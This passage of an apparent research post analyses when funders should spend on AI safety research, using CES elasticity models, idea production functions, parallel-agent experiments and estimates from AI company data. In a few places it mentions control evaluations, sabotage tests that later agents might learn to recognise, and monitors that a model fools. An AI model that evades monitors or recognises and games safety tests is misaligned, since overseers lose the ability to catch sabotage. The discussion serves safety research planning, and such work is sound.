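When σ = 0.5, waiting reduces the value of an AI dollar even if the window is certain to stay open. A second halving lowers that value to 0.64 and a third to 0.40. When σ = 2, each halving brings the yearly gain closer to a full doubling, because AI labor is a growing share of the total.

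Teams also need time to learn how to use better models. *Should we just wait for research systems/models to get better?* argues that this work should start early. It quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that integration delays, safety precautions and the difficulty of speeding up safety work might together remove half the benefit of more capable AI. If starting late halves the value of a team's work, the loss cancels one doubling, which is the gain from a year of waiting in the most favorable row of the table. A funder can avoid part of this loss by paying for software, tests and practice now and saving the rest of the money for large-scale use later.

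The rule applies to the next dollar, not the whole budget. When returns diminish within each year, a funder should usually spend some money this year and some next year. Suppose a dollar saved for a year would have 1.5 times the expected value of a dollar spent now if spending were equal in both years. With Cook and Corlouer's exponent of 0.3 on research spending, the funder should then spend about 1.8 times as much next year as this year.

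### Additive and multiplicative pictures

In *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, the AI safety researcher Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel describes two pictures of research with AI. In the additive picture, solving alignment takes a certain amount of research. People do some of it and AI adds more, and all that matters is whether the total is enough. In the multiplicative picture, people become research managers who direct and judge the work of AI "grad students", and they get more out of the AI if they understand the subject better.

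Economists use similar formulas for whole economies. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) describes two, where φ is the productivity of AI. In the first, AI (M) adds to human labor (H), giving H + φM. In the second, AI multiplies human labor, giving φMH, so more AI always raises what one more worker contributes. According to the paper, the additive form requires an elasticity of substitution far above existing estimates for labor and automation. Those estimates come from the wider economy, so they are only weak evidence about research.

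The bottom row of the two-period table shows the additive case, where σ is infinite. After the price falls, people produce 0.5 of the 50.5 units of output, about 1 percent. Anyone who accepts this case has good reason to regard present human research as marginal, as long as the money can be saved and there is still time to use it after the price falls.

The multiplicative picture is closest to the row where σ = 1. There, R = H^0.5·M^0.5, so an extra unit of human labor adds ten times as much output when M = 100 as when M = 1. Gietelink Oldenziel also uses a factor of ten to illustrate how much more a unit of human research experience built today will be worth at crunch time. If output were H times M, the extra unit of labor would add 100 times as much.

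However, the post also calls people's capacity to oversee and judge AI research the "key bottleneck", which suggests a σ below 1. If people and AI multiply each other's work, a later dollar of AI labor is worth ten times what it was, so a funder has good reason both to train people now and to save for AI labor. If people are a stricter bottleneck, with σ = 0.5, the later dollar is worth 0.04 times what it was, and only the training is attractive. The multiplicative view therefore supports building human understanding early but gives little reason not to save.

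One commenter's experience supports the idea that understanding makes AI more useful. They get value from language models only on questions they can almost answer already, because they can then recognize a convincing wrong answer. They also suggest that the multiplier is negative for some people, meaning that more AI help makes their work worse. The CES function cannot represent this, because extra AI labor never lowers output in that function. A safety team that accepts persuasive but false results could end up worse off than a team without AI, and the model would then overstate what a later dollar buys.

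Another commenter doubted that supervision would remain the bottleneck for long. To get AI to solve a particular problem, a researcher can study that problem now or work on scalable oversight, which includes methods such as monitoring and debate that help people supervise capable AI systems. The commenter expected oversight to help more, because it would let developers use more powerful models at the same risk of catastrophe and would benefit everyone's research. Someone replied that nobody can measure this risk scientifically without the fundamental research that the commenter would postpone. The commenter answered that it is enough for a safety team to be equally worried about two plans for using a model.

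In the two-period model, oversight tools that let one person check twice as much AI research have the same effect as doubling H, which adds 98 percent to output when σ = 0.5. Tools that make it safe to use stronger models raise M instead. Doubling M from 100 to 200 adds only half a percent when σ = 0.5 but 90 percent when σ = 2. The commenter's argument relies mainly on stronger models, so it fits a fairly high σ. A funder who expects a low σ would still want oversight tools, but mainly ones that save human time.

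### When AI takes over more tasks

The two-period model keeps both σ and the weight on human labor constant while AI labor grows a hundredfold. Jones's model allows the division of tasks between people and machines to change, and that change can matter much more than the price of AI labor. In his main example, the elasticity between tasks is 0.5 and machines receive a third of research spending. Even infinitely productive machines speed up progress by a factor of only 2.25 if they do only their present tasks. The limit rises to 4 if they also take over a quarter of what people now do, and to 225 if they take over 90 percent.

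The same change can be put into the two-period example. Let γ be the share of tasks that AI performs, with an elasticity of 0.5 between tasks and each kind of labor spread evenly over its own tasks. Output is then

R = ½ · [γ²/M + (1−γ)²/H]^(−1)

When γ = 0.5, this function is the same as the earlier one with σ = 0.5, and output is 1.98 after the price falls. If AI instead performs 90 percent of tasks, the one unit of human labor can concentrate on the remaining 10 percent, and output rises to about 28. One more dollar of AI labor is then worth 25 times what it was in the first period, compared with 0.04 times in the table.

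A funder can therefore believe that people and AI are strong complements today and still have good reason to save if they expect AI to take over more kinds of research work while the money is invested, including the work that now limits progress. Cheaper code would add little if people still had to judge every result, but an AI that could judge results reliably would make all the other AI labor more valuable. The waiting rule counts such an advance as growth in v. This growth may come in jumps, and a forecast based only on the price of AI labor would miss it.

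Climate economists have run into a similar problem with the CES function. Sgouridis, Kaya and Csala (2016), in *Switching Economics for Physics and the Carbon Price Inflation*, argue that in models where clean energy has to replace fossil fuels entirely, a constant σ makes the last stages of replacement look ever more expensive, whereas past changes of technology followed an S-curve, starting slowly, speeding up and then leveling off. They suggest letting σ vary over time, though they would prefer models based on physical principles. If AI replaces human research tasks along an S-curve, the value of saved money could stay flat for several years and then rise quickly.

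There is also reason to expect σ to rise without any new AI capability. Forethought notes that economists find higher elasticities over longer periods, possibly because firms invent ways of working that suit their new mix of inputs. That argument is about AI labor and compute, but it also applies to people and AI. A laboratory might at first have its staff review every AI experiment, and later reorganize so that they review only those that a conclusion depends on. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) gives a formal example in which every firm uses its inputs in fixed proportions, yet under certain assumptions the economy as a whole follows a CES function. The constants in that function depend on how firms organize their work, so they can change when firms reorganize.

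M may also be a poor measure of AI labor because extra copies of an agent can find the same improvements. According to *Does AI speed up research?*, AI agents in March 2026 could find improvements to leading algorithms worth about one week of skilled human work, but running an agent twice did not give two weeks' worth. The post compares an agent to a robot that picks every apple up to a certain height, leaving few for a second robot of the same height. Suppose, for illustration, that useful AI labor grows only with the square root of the amount bought. Buying 100 times as much then provides 10 times as much useful labor, so even with perfect substitutes a later dollar is worth 10 times as much as an earlier one, instead of 100 times. This objection is strongest when many copies work on one problem. It is weaker for a field with many separate problems, and a more capable model can find improvements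 that older models would miss no matter how many copies were run.

### When the number of researchers can grow

The model also assumes that nobody can hire more people in the second period, which is why it produces the 0.04. If the field could hire at today's salaries and σ = 0.5, it would respond to cheap AI labor by moving money toward people. It would spend about $91 million of a $100 million budget on people and $9 million on AI labor. Jones's formula for a laboratory that can divide its budget freely then gives an output of 3.3 instead of 1.98, so each later dollar would buy 3.3 times as much research as a dollar today. Saving would be reasonable even if people and AI labor were strong complements, but most of the saved money would go to salaries.

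Hiring on that scale would be difficult because the field would need nearly twice as many researchers, all good at the work that AI cannot do. If the field could grow by only half, output would reach about 3.0, and the field would still be short of people. *we need unhobbled donors* argues that new people and organizations take time to become useful, and that giving too early does little harm compared with giving too late. The first point is a good reason to treat human capacity as nearly fixed over a year or two. The second holds for training and recruitment, but not for AI labor that will be much cheaper next year.

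Existing researchers can also become more productive, for example by learning to use AI well. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, in *AI in Science*, distinguish ordinary scientists from those who are expert in using AI, and find in their model that better AI raises productivity more when a larger share of scientists are experts. If training doubled what each researcher could direct and check, it would have the same effect in the two-period model as doubling H. It would probably cost less than doubling the number of researchers, although some of the skills might go out of date when the next models arrive.

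## How early findings affect later research

The waiting rule compares what a dollar of research buys at different times, and it treats each purchase as separate from the others. In practice researchers build on earlier results, so work done this year can change how much later work achieves. Economists describe this with an idea production function, a formula for how fast knowledge grows given research effort and the knowledge already held:

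dS/dt = δ·R^λ·S^φ

S is the stock of knowledge, R is the yearly research effort of people and AI models together, and δ (delta) sets how productive that effort is. The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much discovery speeds up when more researchers work at once. If λ = 1, doubling the effort doubles the speed of discovery. If λ = 0.5, doubling it raises the speed by only 41 percent, for instance because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent φ (phi) determines whether existing knowledge helps or hinders further discovery. Cook and Corlouer write η for λ and α for φ, and use λ for decay.

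The formula comes from the theory of economic growth. In Paul Romer's 1990 model, λ and φ are both 1, so a country that doubles its number of researchers also doubles its growth rate. *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (Charles Jones, 1995) argued that this prediction conflicts with the record of industrialized countries and proposed a modified model in which φ is less than 1. *Growth and Ideas* (Jones, 2004) compares research with a positive φ to standing on the shoulders of earlier researchers, and research with a negative φ to fishing in a pond stocked with 100 fish, where each catch makes the next one harder.

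Jones also stresses that any number of people can use an idea at the same time, whereas a scientist can work on only one project at a time. This difference matters more as AI labor gets cheaper. For example, a thousand AI researchers can all use a test that one person designs this year.

### What the estimates measure

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compares research effort with the growth it produced in a range of industries, products and firms. Doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. For the US economy as a whole, the paper's 2017 draft reports that research effort has risen by a factor of 23 since the 1930s. Research productivity (percentage growth per unit of effort) has fallen by a factor of 41, halving about every 13 years.

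*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) reanalyzed the US data and added several kinds of software. The table converts the estimates to λ and φ. The last column, λ/(1−φ), is the long-run percentage growth in knowledge for each 1 percent growth in effort.

| Field | λ | φ | λ/(1−φ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US productivity (Bloom and colleagues) | 1, assumed | −2.1 | 0.32 |
| US productivity (Erdil and colleagues) | 1.3 | −4.4 | 0.25 |
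| Computer chips (Bloom and colleagues) | 1, assumed | 0.8 | 5 |
| Computer chess | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 2.1 | 0.35 | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.3 | −0.3 | 1.1 |

Many of these values of λ and φ are close to guesses. In the US data, effort and productivity rose together so steadily that 67 years of figures contain about as much information as three independent observations. Erdil and colleagues could not rule out that λ is zero, which would mean that the measured effort had no influence on productivity. The last three rows each rest on a single average growth rate for the output, so they depend heavily on the starting assumptions. For computer vision, λ could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 6.

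The ratio in the last column is easier to estimate than λ and φ separately, but a funder choosing when to spend needs both values. A ratio of 0.25 fits λ = 1 with φ = −3, where researchers working at the same time don't reduce one another's productivity but each discovery makes the next much harder. It fits λ = 0.25 with φ = 0 equally well, where crowding is severe and earlier discoveries don't affect later ones. Severe crowding is a strong reason to avoid a short burst of research, but it is present only in the second case.

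Chess is the best-measured case. Erdil and colleagues had 255 measurements of the chess program Stockfish and daily counts of the tests its developers ran. They found that effort had a statistically significant effect, with λ at about 0.4. Even here, the meaning of φ depends on the unit of output. Erdil and colleagues measure progress by how much less computing the program needs for the same strength of play, and by that measure existing knowledge makes further progress easier. Measured in Elo ratings, which chess players use, further progress gets harder. After a gain of 143 Elo points, which corresponds to a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency, the same effort produces efficiency gains that are 69 percent larger in absolute terms but adds 38 percent fewer Elo points.

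*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists older estimates, which range from 0.1 to 0.85 for the exponent on research effort and from 0.02 to 1.44 for the exponent on existing knowledge. Several of the studies used patents. Most of the values for effort are below 0.5, which suggests more crowding than most of the rows above do.

None of these figures measures safety research. The field has no measure of progress like an Elo rating or a crop yield, so a value of φ for it would mean little until someone defined what S counts. The field is also young, and φ may change as a field ages. In their 2017 draft, Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity for two categories of cancer rose from 1975 until the mid-1980s and then began to fall.

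### What an early finding adds

The table illustrates the effect of φ by comparing a starting stock of 1 with a starting stock of 1.1, a difference of one early finding worth 0.1. It assumes that λ and δ are 1 and that a field will do ten units of research at some later time.

| φ | Final stock, starting from 1 | Final stock, starting from 1.1 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 4.58 | 4.61 | 0.02 |
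| 0 | 11 | 11.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 36 | 36.59 | 0.59 |

When φ = 0.5, the finding makes later research more productive and is eventually worth about six times its original value. When φ = −1, most of its value is lost because the field would have made up most of the difference anyway. In general, the multiplier on a small early gain is the ratio of the final stock to the starting stock, raised to the power φ. With 100 units of later research instead of ten, the multiplier rises from 6 to 51 when φ = 0.5 and falls from 0.22 to 0.07 when φ = −1.

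It is tempting to conclude that a positive φ favors spending early. However, the table compares having the finding with not having it, and the funder's real alternative is to do the same amount of research later. Solving the equation gives

S_end^(1−φ) = S_start^(1−φ) + (1−φ)·δ·(total of R^λ over all years)

The final stock depends on total research effort, regardless of the order of the years. When φ = 0.5, raising the starting stock from 1 to 1.1 takes about 0.1 units of effort and raises the final stock by 0.59. Adding those 0.1 units to later research instead has the same effect. If AI makes research effort ten times cheaper in the meantime, the same money buys one unit and adds about ten times as much to the final stock, whether φ is positive or negative.

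This weakens the argument that early research is like an investment. In this formula, early research contributes no more than the same effort would later, as long as later researchers could do the same work and the results are not needed before then. The case for early work therefore has to rest on other reasons. The window may close, as the waiting rule allows for, or crowding may limit what a field can do in a short time. Some early work may also raise δ, the productivity of all later effort, instead of just adding another finding.

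### Crowding in a short burst

Suppose λ = 0.5, φ = 0 and δ = 1, and a field has 100 units of effort to use. If it uses them all in one year, it produces √100 = 10 units of knowledge. If it uses 25 units a year for four years, it produces 5 a year, or 20 in total, which is twice as much. Spreading the effort over four years would produce 41 percent more knowledge if λ were 0.75, and 2.3 times as much at the value estimated for chess.

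A funder who saves money for a short automation window faces this loss, and cheaper research has to make up for it. If effort costs a quarter as much in the fourth year, saving everything for that year buys 400 units of effort, which again produce 20 units of knowledge. Spreading the money evenly produces 25. The best schedule saves four sevenths for the last year and produces 26.5. If effort instead becomes 100 times cheaper, the best schedule saves 97 percent, and saving everything is almost as good. Crowding is therefore a strong argument against a single burst of spending when prices fall by a factor of a few, but a weak one when they fall by a factor of a hundred.

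A burst of spending may also cause more crowding than the historical estimates imply. In their 2017 draft, Bloom and colleagues expected duplication and talent shortages to be worse when a field doubles its research within a year than when it grows gradually, and most of the data cover gradual growth over decades. Crowding also depends on the whole field's effort, so a funder that provides 5 percent of the money can't avoid it by spreading out its own grants if everyone else spends in the same year.

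### Is λ the same for copies of one model?

When a field hires many people quickly, the later recruits are usually less able than the first. Copies of an AI model are all equally capable, but they may duplicate one another's work more than human researchers would, because they have the same training and tend to have the same ideas.

*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much the ideas of AI researchers overlap. It describes an experiment in which language models read scientific papers and proposed new hypotheses to extend them. On one set of papers, ten hypotheses from a single model amounted to only 2.9 distinct ones after allowing for similarity, while ten from ten different models amounted to 3.6. If research progress were proportional to the number of distinct hypotheses, λ would be about 0.46 for copies of one model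 and 0.56 for a mixture, both within the range of estimates for human research. Buying from several AI companies would then help only a little. However, copies that propose the same hypothesis may still learn different things by testing it in different ways.

Results from longer tasks are more favorable. *Fork-and-Flush* (Cai, Ziakas et al., 2026) ran the same agent eight times on one programming problem. The runs settled into five different approaches, with final scores between 68 and 100. The paper also compared two ways of using a fixed compute budget on 13 tasks. A single agent using the whole budget had an average normalized score of 0.47. Taking the best result from four separate agents, each with a quarter of the budget, raised the score to 0.54.

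With λ = 0.5 and φ = 0, the formula predicts that one agent working for four hours should achieve twice as much as four agents working for one hour. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison on four tasks and found the opposite on three of them, where four parallel agents did better than one for the same money. The single agent seems to have done worse because it made smaller changes and reasoned less about each one as its record of past attempts grew. The parallel agents also slowed down on one task, where their average score rose by only 1.2 percent in the second half of the budget. These tests involved four agents, so they don't show how ten thousand would perform.

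How the copies work together matters at least as much as how many there are. Cai and colleagues' own method periodically starts four new agents from the current files, without the earlier conversation, and continues with the most successful one. It scored 0.78 on the same budget. *Athanor* (2026) reports earlier work in which identical agents sharing a workspace did better than independent ones when a verifier, an automatic check of results, showed which agent's progress to build on. All the tasks in the two experiments had such a check, but much safety research does not. Without one, a team of copies might spread a mistake as quickly as an improvement. Funding reliable tests now may therefore reduce crowding later.

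### Work that makes later research more productive

A good test can also raise δ. Suppose it lets researchers learn 10 percent more from each unit of effort. If φ = 0, the test adds one unit of knowledge when ten units of research follow it, and 100 when 1,000 units follow. An ordinary finding worth 0.1 adds 0.1 in both cases. Cheap AI labor therefore makes early work on tests, definitions and research tools more valuable, while ordinary early findings become a smaller share of the total.

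This holds only if later researchers would not soon have designed the same test. Suppose the 1,000 units are spread evenly over a two-year automation window, and AI models could design an equally good test in the first month. The early test speeds up only that month's work and adds about 4 units instead of 100. If the models would need a year to design one, the early test adds 50. The best early projects are therefore those that help a lot of later work and that AI will be slow to automate.

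The AI safety researcher Erik Jenner reached a similar view by asking whether his own work was badly timed. He was doing experiments on interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, and on detecting when a model behaves normally for abnormal internal reasons. He thought that AI might later do much of this work, and that developers might not strictly need it to safely use the first AI systems capable of doing it. If both are true, it makes sense to leave the work until AI can speed it up. The second condition is essential because developers can't rely on automated researchers to invent a safety method they need before they can use those researchers.

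Jenner therefore favored two kinds of work now. The first is developing less speculative methods for using early, powerful AI systems safely, such as control evaluations, which test whether safeguards would hold if a model tried to get around them. The second is work that will be important for later systems and that AI will automate late. Ideally, this work also helps make automation possible. For example, it may be hard for AI to work out what counts as a good explanation of a neural network's behavior. Once people have a precise definition, AI models can safely search for explanations that meet it. If nobody can safely automate such research without the definition, the early work is worth the full 100 units in the example above.

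Jenner gave two reasons for not shifting the portfolio too far. Conceptual research is hard to do without experiments, so people may need to run some now to learn which definitions are useful, even if AI could run the same ones more cheaply later. He also did not trust his own forecasts of which research AI would take over first, and thought the best portfolio might not look very different from one that ignored automation. Someone replied that doing research by hand could give people useful experience for automating it. Jenner agreed, but said that experiments done to support other work would probably differ in kind and amount from experiments done for their own sake.

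The first reason limits how much experimental work a funder should cut, but it doesn't justify large experimental programs whose main product is their results. The second is more serious, because a funder who guesses wrong could pay people to write definitions that AI would have written in a week. But even a quite unreliable forecast can be useful. If there is only a one in four chance that AI would be too slow to produce the test in the example, the early version has an expected value of at least 25 units.

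### When AI designs change

Early work can also lose value when developers change how they build AI. A method for reading the internal states of one kind of model may not work on the next. At Cook and Corlouer's decay rate of 3 percent a year, research keeps 94 percent of its value after two years. If a method loses half its value every year, only a quarter remains after two years, and the same effort made two years later would count for four times as much. That would be a good reason to wait even if research gets no cheaper. A mathematical definition and a tool for one model are unlikely to lose value at the same rate.

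Earlier work may also lose its value suddenly. Stockfish's developers spent years refining rules for judging positions, then in 2020 they introduced a small neural network to judge them, which made the program play much better. Much of the work on rules lost its value, but the developers could keep using Fishtest, the platform on which volunteers' computers test each proposed change, because a test of whether a program plays better chess does not depend on how the program chooses its moves. A test of whether an AI agent sabotages a task can also remain useful after the agent's design changes, provided that the test is based on the agent's actions and later agents don't learn to recognize it.

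Concepts may not last as long as this suggests. The AI safety researcher Dmitry Vaintrob warns in *Dmitry Vaintrob's Shortform* that detailed plans can commit people too strongly to their current understanding, in a field where new ideas arrive within months. He still sees value in planning where that understanding is likely to hold at least partly, such as on how AI will interact with governments. A precise definition based on a mistaken picture of future systems could do harm if thousands of AI researchers then worked to satisfy it.

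Tan and colleagues' experiment is a small example of how old work can hold back new work. They took agents that had stopped making progress and either let them continue with their full history or started new agents with only the best result so far. Continuing raised scores by 1.4 to 1.9 percent, while starting again raised them by 4.5 to 9.2 percent and cost little more than half as much. In these tasks, though, the best program already contained most of what earlier attempts had achieved. A safety team would want to keep some records of failure, because it can't tell from a monitor that passes every test which other monitors a model fooled.

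Unlike a finished method, trained people can adapt when a design changes. Someone who has spent two years testing monitors on today's models knows many ways such tests go wrong, and can use much of this knowledge to check AI-written research on a new kind of model.

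## Estimates of how easily compute replaces researchers

The examples so far have assumed values of σ. Whitfill and Wu made the first estimate based on data from AI companies, covering OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They wanted to know whether AI models that do AI research could make progress explosive without more chips. This depends on σ between research labor and experiment compute, which also determines how much a safety team with a budget for only 20 tests gains from cheap AI labor.

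### Reading σ from what companies buy

Because σ describes how a cost-minimizing buyer responds to relative prices, a company's purchases can reveal it. Let K be experiment compute, H the number of employees, w the wage and r the price of compute. The CES function then implies

ln(K/H) = σ·ln(w/r) + constant

so σ is the slope of a line through the data on logarithmic scales. If wages double relative to the price of compute, compute per employee rises by 41 percent when σ = 0.5, doubles when σ = 1 and rises sixfold when σ = 2.58. The method needs no measure of research output, but it does assume that companies minimize costs.

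Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. The observations start in 2014 for DeepMind, 2016 for OpenAI, 2022 for Anthropic and 2023 for DeepSeek. The headcounts include all employees, not only researchers. Wages come from financial statements for DeepMind up to 2023 and OpenAI up to 2018, and otherwise from job postings and salary websites. Compute prices are rental rates for the chips that each company probably used.

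The figures for experiment compute are the weakest. Whitfill and Wu estimated how much compute each company used to train its models and assumed that experiments always used a third as much, because a news report gave that ratio for OpenAI in 2024. But Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for the same company and year in which experiments used 90 percent of research and development compute and final training runs used 10 percent. Using the wrong ratio doesn't affect the slope if the true ratio stayed constant, but it can distort σ if the true ratio changed.

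### Why the same data give two answers

The baseline estimate of σ is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for errors in the data. At that value, labor and experiment compute would be strong substitutes.

The second version replaces the amount of compute with the number of "frontier experiments" it can pay for, meaning experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs. This number is E = x·K/T, where T is training compute and x allows for learning from smaller runs. If a run at a thousandth of full size is as informative as a full one, x is 1,000. Each experiment costs rT/x, so it gets more expensive as models grow, even if chips get cheaper. The equation becomes

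ln(K/H) = σ·ln(w/r) + (1−σ)·ln T + constant

and the estimate of σ falls to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, or 0.42 after allowing for data errors. A negative σ is impossible in this model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make labor and frontier experiments perfect complements.

A simplified example shows how the same facts can support both results. Suppose wages stay constant, compute becomes ten times cheaper, and the largest training runs use 100 times as much compute. The company responds by giving each employee 100 times as much compute. If we measure inputs in compute, the price relative to wages fell tenfold and the amount per employee rose a hundredfold, so σ is 2. If we measure them in frontier experiments, each experiment costs ten times as much but the number per employee hasn't changed, so σ is 0.

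The table shows how the estimates change with the data and method. Standard errors, without the allowance for data errors, are in brackets.

| Data or method | σ with experiment compute | σ with frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
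| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Relative prices predicted from local wages | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout. That is true of the right-hand column, but an estimate of 0.89 makes compute and researchers weak complements, so the baseline finding depends on how one prices compute.

The baseline version uses better data. However, if raw compute were the right input, adding the size of training runs to the equation should not change σ, but it changes σ enormously. This favors the frontier version, but that version has a serious weakness, because experiment compute in the data is fixed at a third of training compute and the number of frontier experiments never changes. Its near-zero estimate of σ therefore depends on how headcounts moved as prices and training runs changed, and Whitfill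 and Wu acknowledge that it could be badly wrong.

### Objections and replies

The sample is only four companies, and their industry changed a great deal in ten years. When Whitfill and Wu posted their results online, one commenter doubted that wages and rental prices reflect what these companies pay. Employees receive much of their pay in shares, which had become hundreds of times more valuable since 2017. Fast-growing companies also have to train and manage new staff, so each new employee costs more than their salary. If these costs rose over time, the data understate how much more expensive labor became, and the baseline σ is too high.

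The commenter also suggested that companies buy compute for other reasons, such as serving customers or preparing for automated research, and that some get it through partnerships rather than at market prices. Whitfill accepted that hiring costs and bulk discounts may mean costs aren't proportional to the amount bought, and that this would bias the estimate. Adding the previous year's headcount to the equation might partly correct this.

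The commenter had another reason to doubt that companies minimize costs. They guessed that Anthropic would gain about 2.5 times as much from a percentage increase in researchers as from the same increase in compute, yet it seemed to spend only 0.28 times as much on researchers as on compute. If Anthropic minimized costs, these ratios would be equal in the Cobb-Douglas case, but they differ by a factor of nine. Whitfill replied that OpenAI reportedly spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024. If Anthropic's spending ratio were similar, the gap would shrink to a factor of about 3.6, which is still large.

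Another reader calculated that the paper's method implies OpenAI used about $30 million of research compute in 2024, when the company spent at least $1 billion. Whitfill answered that the error doesn't affect σ as long as it is unrelated to relative prices, but agreed that it should make people less certain of the results. He also accepted that the baseline ignores better algorithms, which let the same chips do more research. If improved algorithms count as extra compute, compute per employee rose faster and its price fell faster than the data show. This lowers an estimate of 2.58 toward 1. It doesn't change the frontier version, because the improvement applies equally to experiments and training runs.

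Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, later called the findings inconclusive. That seems right. The average of the two estimates is no better a guide than either of them, because they describe different inputs.

### The figure from manufacturing

Before this work, people borrowed estimates for AI research from other industries. Researchers at Epoch AI, an organization that studies trends in AI, cited Oberfield and Raval's 2014 estimate that the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labor and capital in US manufacturing is 0.7. If labor and compute have equal weights, that value implies that unlimited labor could speed up research only about fivefold while compute stays fixed.

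Economic estimates of σ run from about 0.45 to 0.87, which imply maximum speed-ups of between 2 and 100 times. Tom Davidson of Forethought argues that the true value for AI research is higher, and puts it between 0.83 and 1. He considers a maximum speed-up below 10 implausible and one below 30 doubtful, because trillions of extremely capable researchers could run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones early and make every piece of software more efficient. A washing machine factory, by contrast, has no obvious equivalent of a small-scale experiment and less to gain from optimizing each step. Davidson bases his estimate on his own reasoning and conversations with AI researchers, not on measurements.

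Davidson's second reason is that experiments need less compute as algorithms improve. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. A skeptic can answer that only experiments near the frontier are informative, and that their number stays fixed. Davidson replies that their number fell over the past ten years, because training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute, but algorithmic progress did not slow down. If he is right about the history, it is also evidence against the frontier version's estimate of zero. However, one reader pointed out that a company can keep running as many experiments as before if its budget grows. For example, a company that spends $100 million per model can spend another $50 million on 500 runs, each a thousandth of full size.

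Davidson also notes that AI companies can keep making progress if even one route to it uses little compute. If large experiments become the bottleneck, companies can work on better training data or better software around existing models. The CES function with a low σ leaves out this flexibility.

### Can one σ hold across many orders of magnitude?

Some critics reject the CES function for changes this large. One reader of Davidson's article estimated that compute for AI experiments grew by a factor of about 100 million in 13 years, while the number of researchers grew by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. If companies had started by spending equal amounts on each and σ were 0.7, compute's share of the research budget should have fallen below 2 percent, because labor would have become by far the scarcer input. OpenAI's reported spending in 2024 puts compute's share near 60 percent.

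Davidson agreed that this is strong evidence against a low σ between labor and raw compute, but thought σ could still be low between labor and the number of frontier experiments. That number has not grown much, while effective research labor, after allowing for duplication and less able recruits, has grown perhaps tenfold. With σ = 0.7, labor's share of spending would then fall from 50 to 27 percent, so more labor would still be useful. Others answered the original objection by pointing out that the price of compute also fell enormously. After such a change, buyers would shift the proportions of even fairly strong complements, so growth in quantities is weak evidence about σ unless the change in prices is taken into account.

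In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland ask readers to imagine an AI company with fewer researchers and less time but the same total compute. They argue that anyone who expects this company to make much less progress should also expect a company with many automated researchers to make much more. Davidson discussed a similar case, in which the staff think ten times more slowly. A defender of the CES function could say that these staff would have more compute than they could use, whereas real researchers constantly ask for more. That would mean today's companies happen to be near the point where extra labor stops helping. Davidson found this explanation unlikely, since even a slow team could use spare compute for an automated search.

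In Davidson's calculations, the exact value of σ between 0.83 and 1 makes little difference until research labor has grown by several orders of magnitude. Whitfill adds that σ may change. If it falls as labor becomes abundant, research could speed up for a while and then be limited by compute.

### What Anthropic's code output implies

Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, used a different kind of evidence. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa asked what this implies for researcher uplift, the factor by which AI tools multiply a researcher's effective output. In this analysis, σ measures how well coding replaces the rest of a researcher's work, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues.

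In Kwa's model, researchers spent half their time coding before AI. AI then makes coding g times faster and nothing else any faster, and researchers divide their hours in the most productive way. With U for uplift and M for the growth in code output,

U = [½·g^(σ−1) + ½]^(1/(σ−1))

M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

The second equation multiplies the gain in coding speed by the change in time spent coding. Setting M to 8 gives the following results.

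| σ between coding and other work | Coding speed-up per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 0.7 | 12.5 | 32% | 2.80 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

METR's *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output* explains that uplift stays close to 2.8 because two effects nearly cancel. If coding and other research work are complements, researchers spend less of their time coding, so coding must have become far faster to produce eight times as much code, but the extra code adds less value. If they are substitutes, researchers spend more of their time coding, so the speed-up per hour is smaller, but each unit of code adds more value.

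The cancellation occurs because 8 happens to be close to e², or 7.4. If code output had grown 64-fold, uplift would be 3.8 when σ = 0.5, 8 when σ = 1 and 17 when σ = 2. The result also depends heavily on how much time researchers spent coding before AI. With 8-fold growth and σ = 1, uplift is 1.9 if that share was 30 percent and 4.3 if it was 70 percent.

The table also gives a lower bound on σ. If σ were 0, coding and other work would be useful only in fixed proportions. Researchers who could code instantly would then spend all their time on other work. They would do twice as much of it and want only twice as much code, so an eightfold increase in code would be impossible. If σ were 0.3, an eightfold increase would require coding to be 114 times faster and to take up only 3.5 percent of researchers' time. Kwa finds it reasonable to believe that the speed-up is below 23 and the share of time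 above 17 percent, which puts σ above 0.5.

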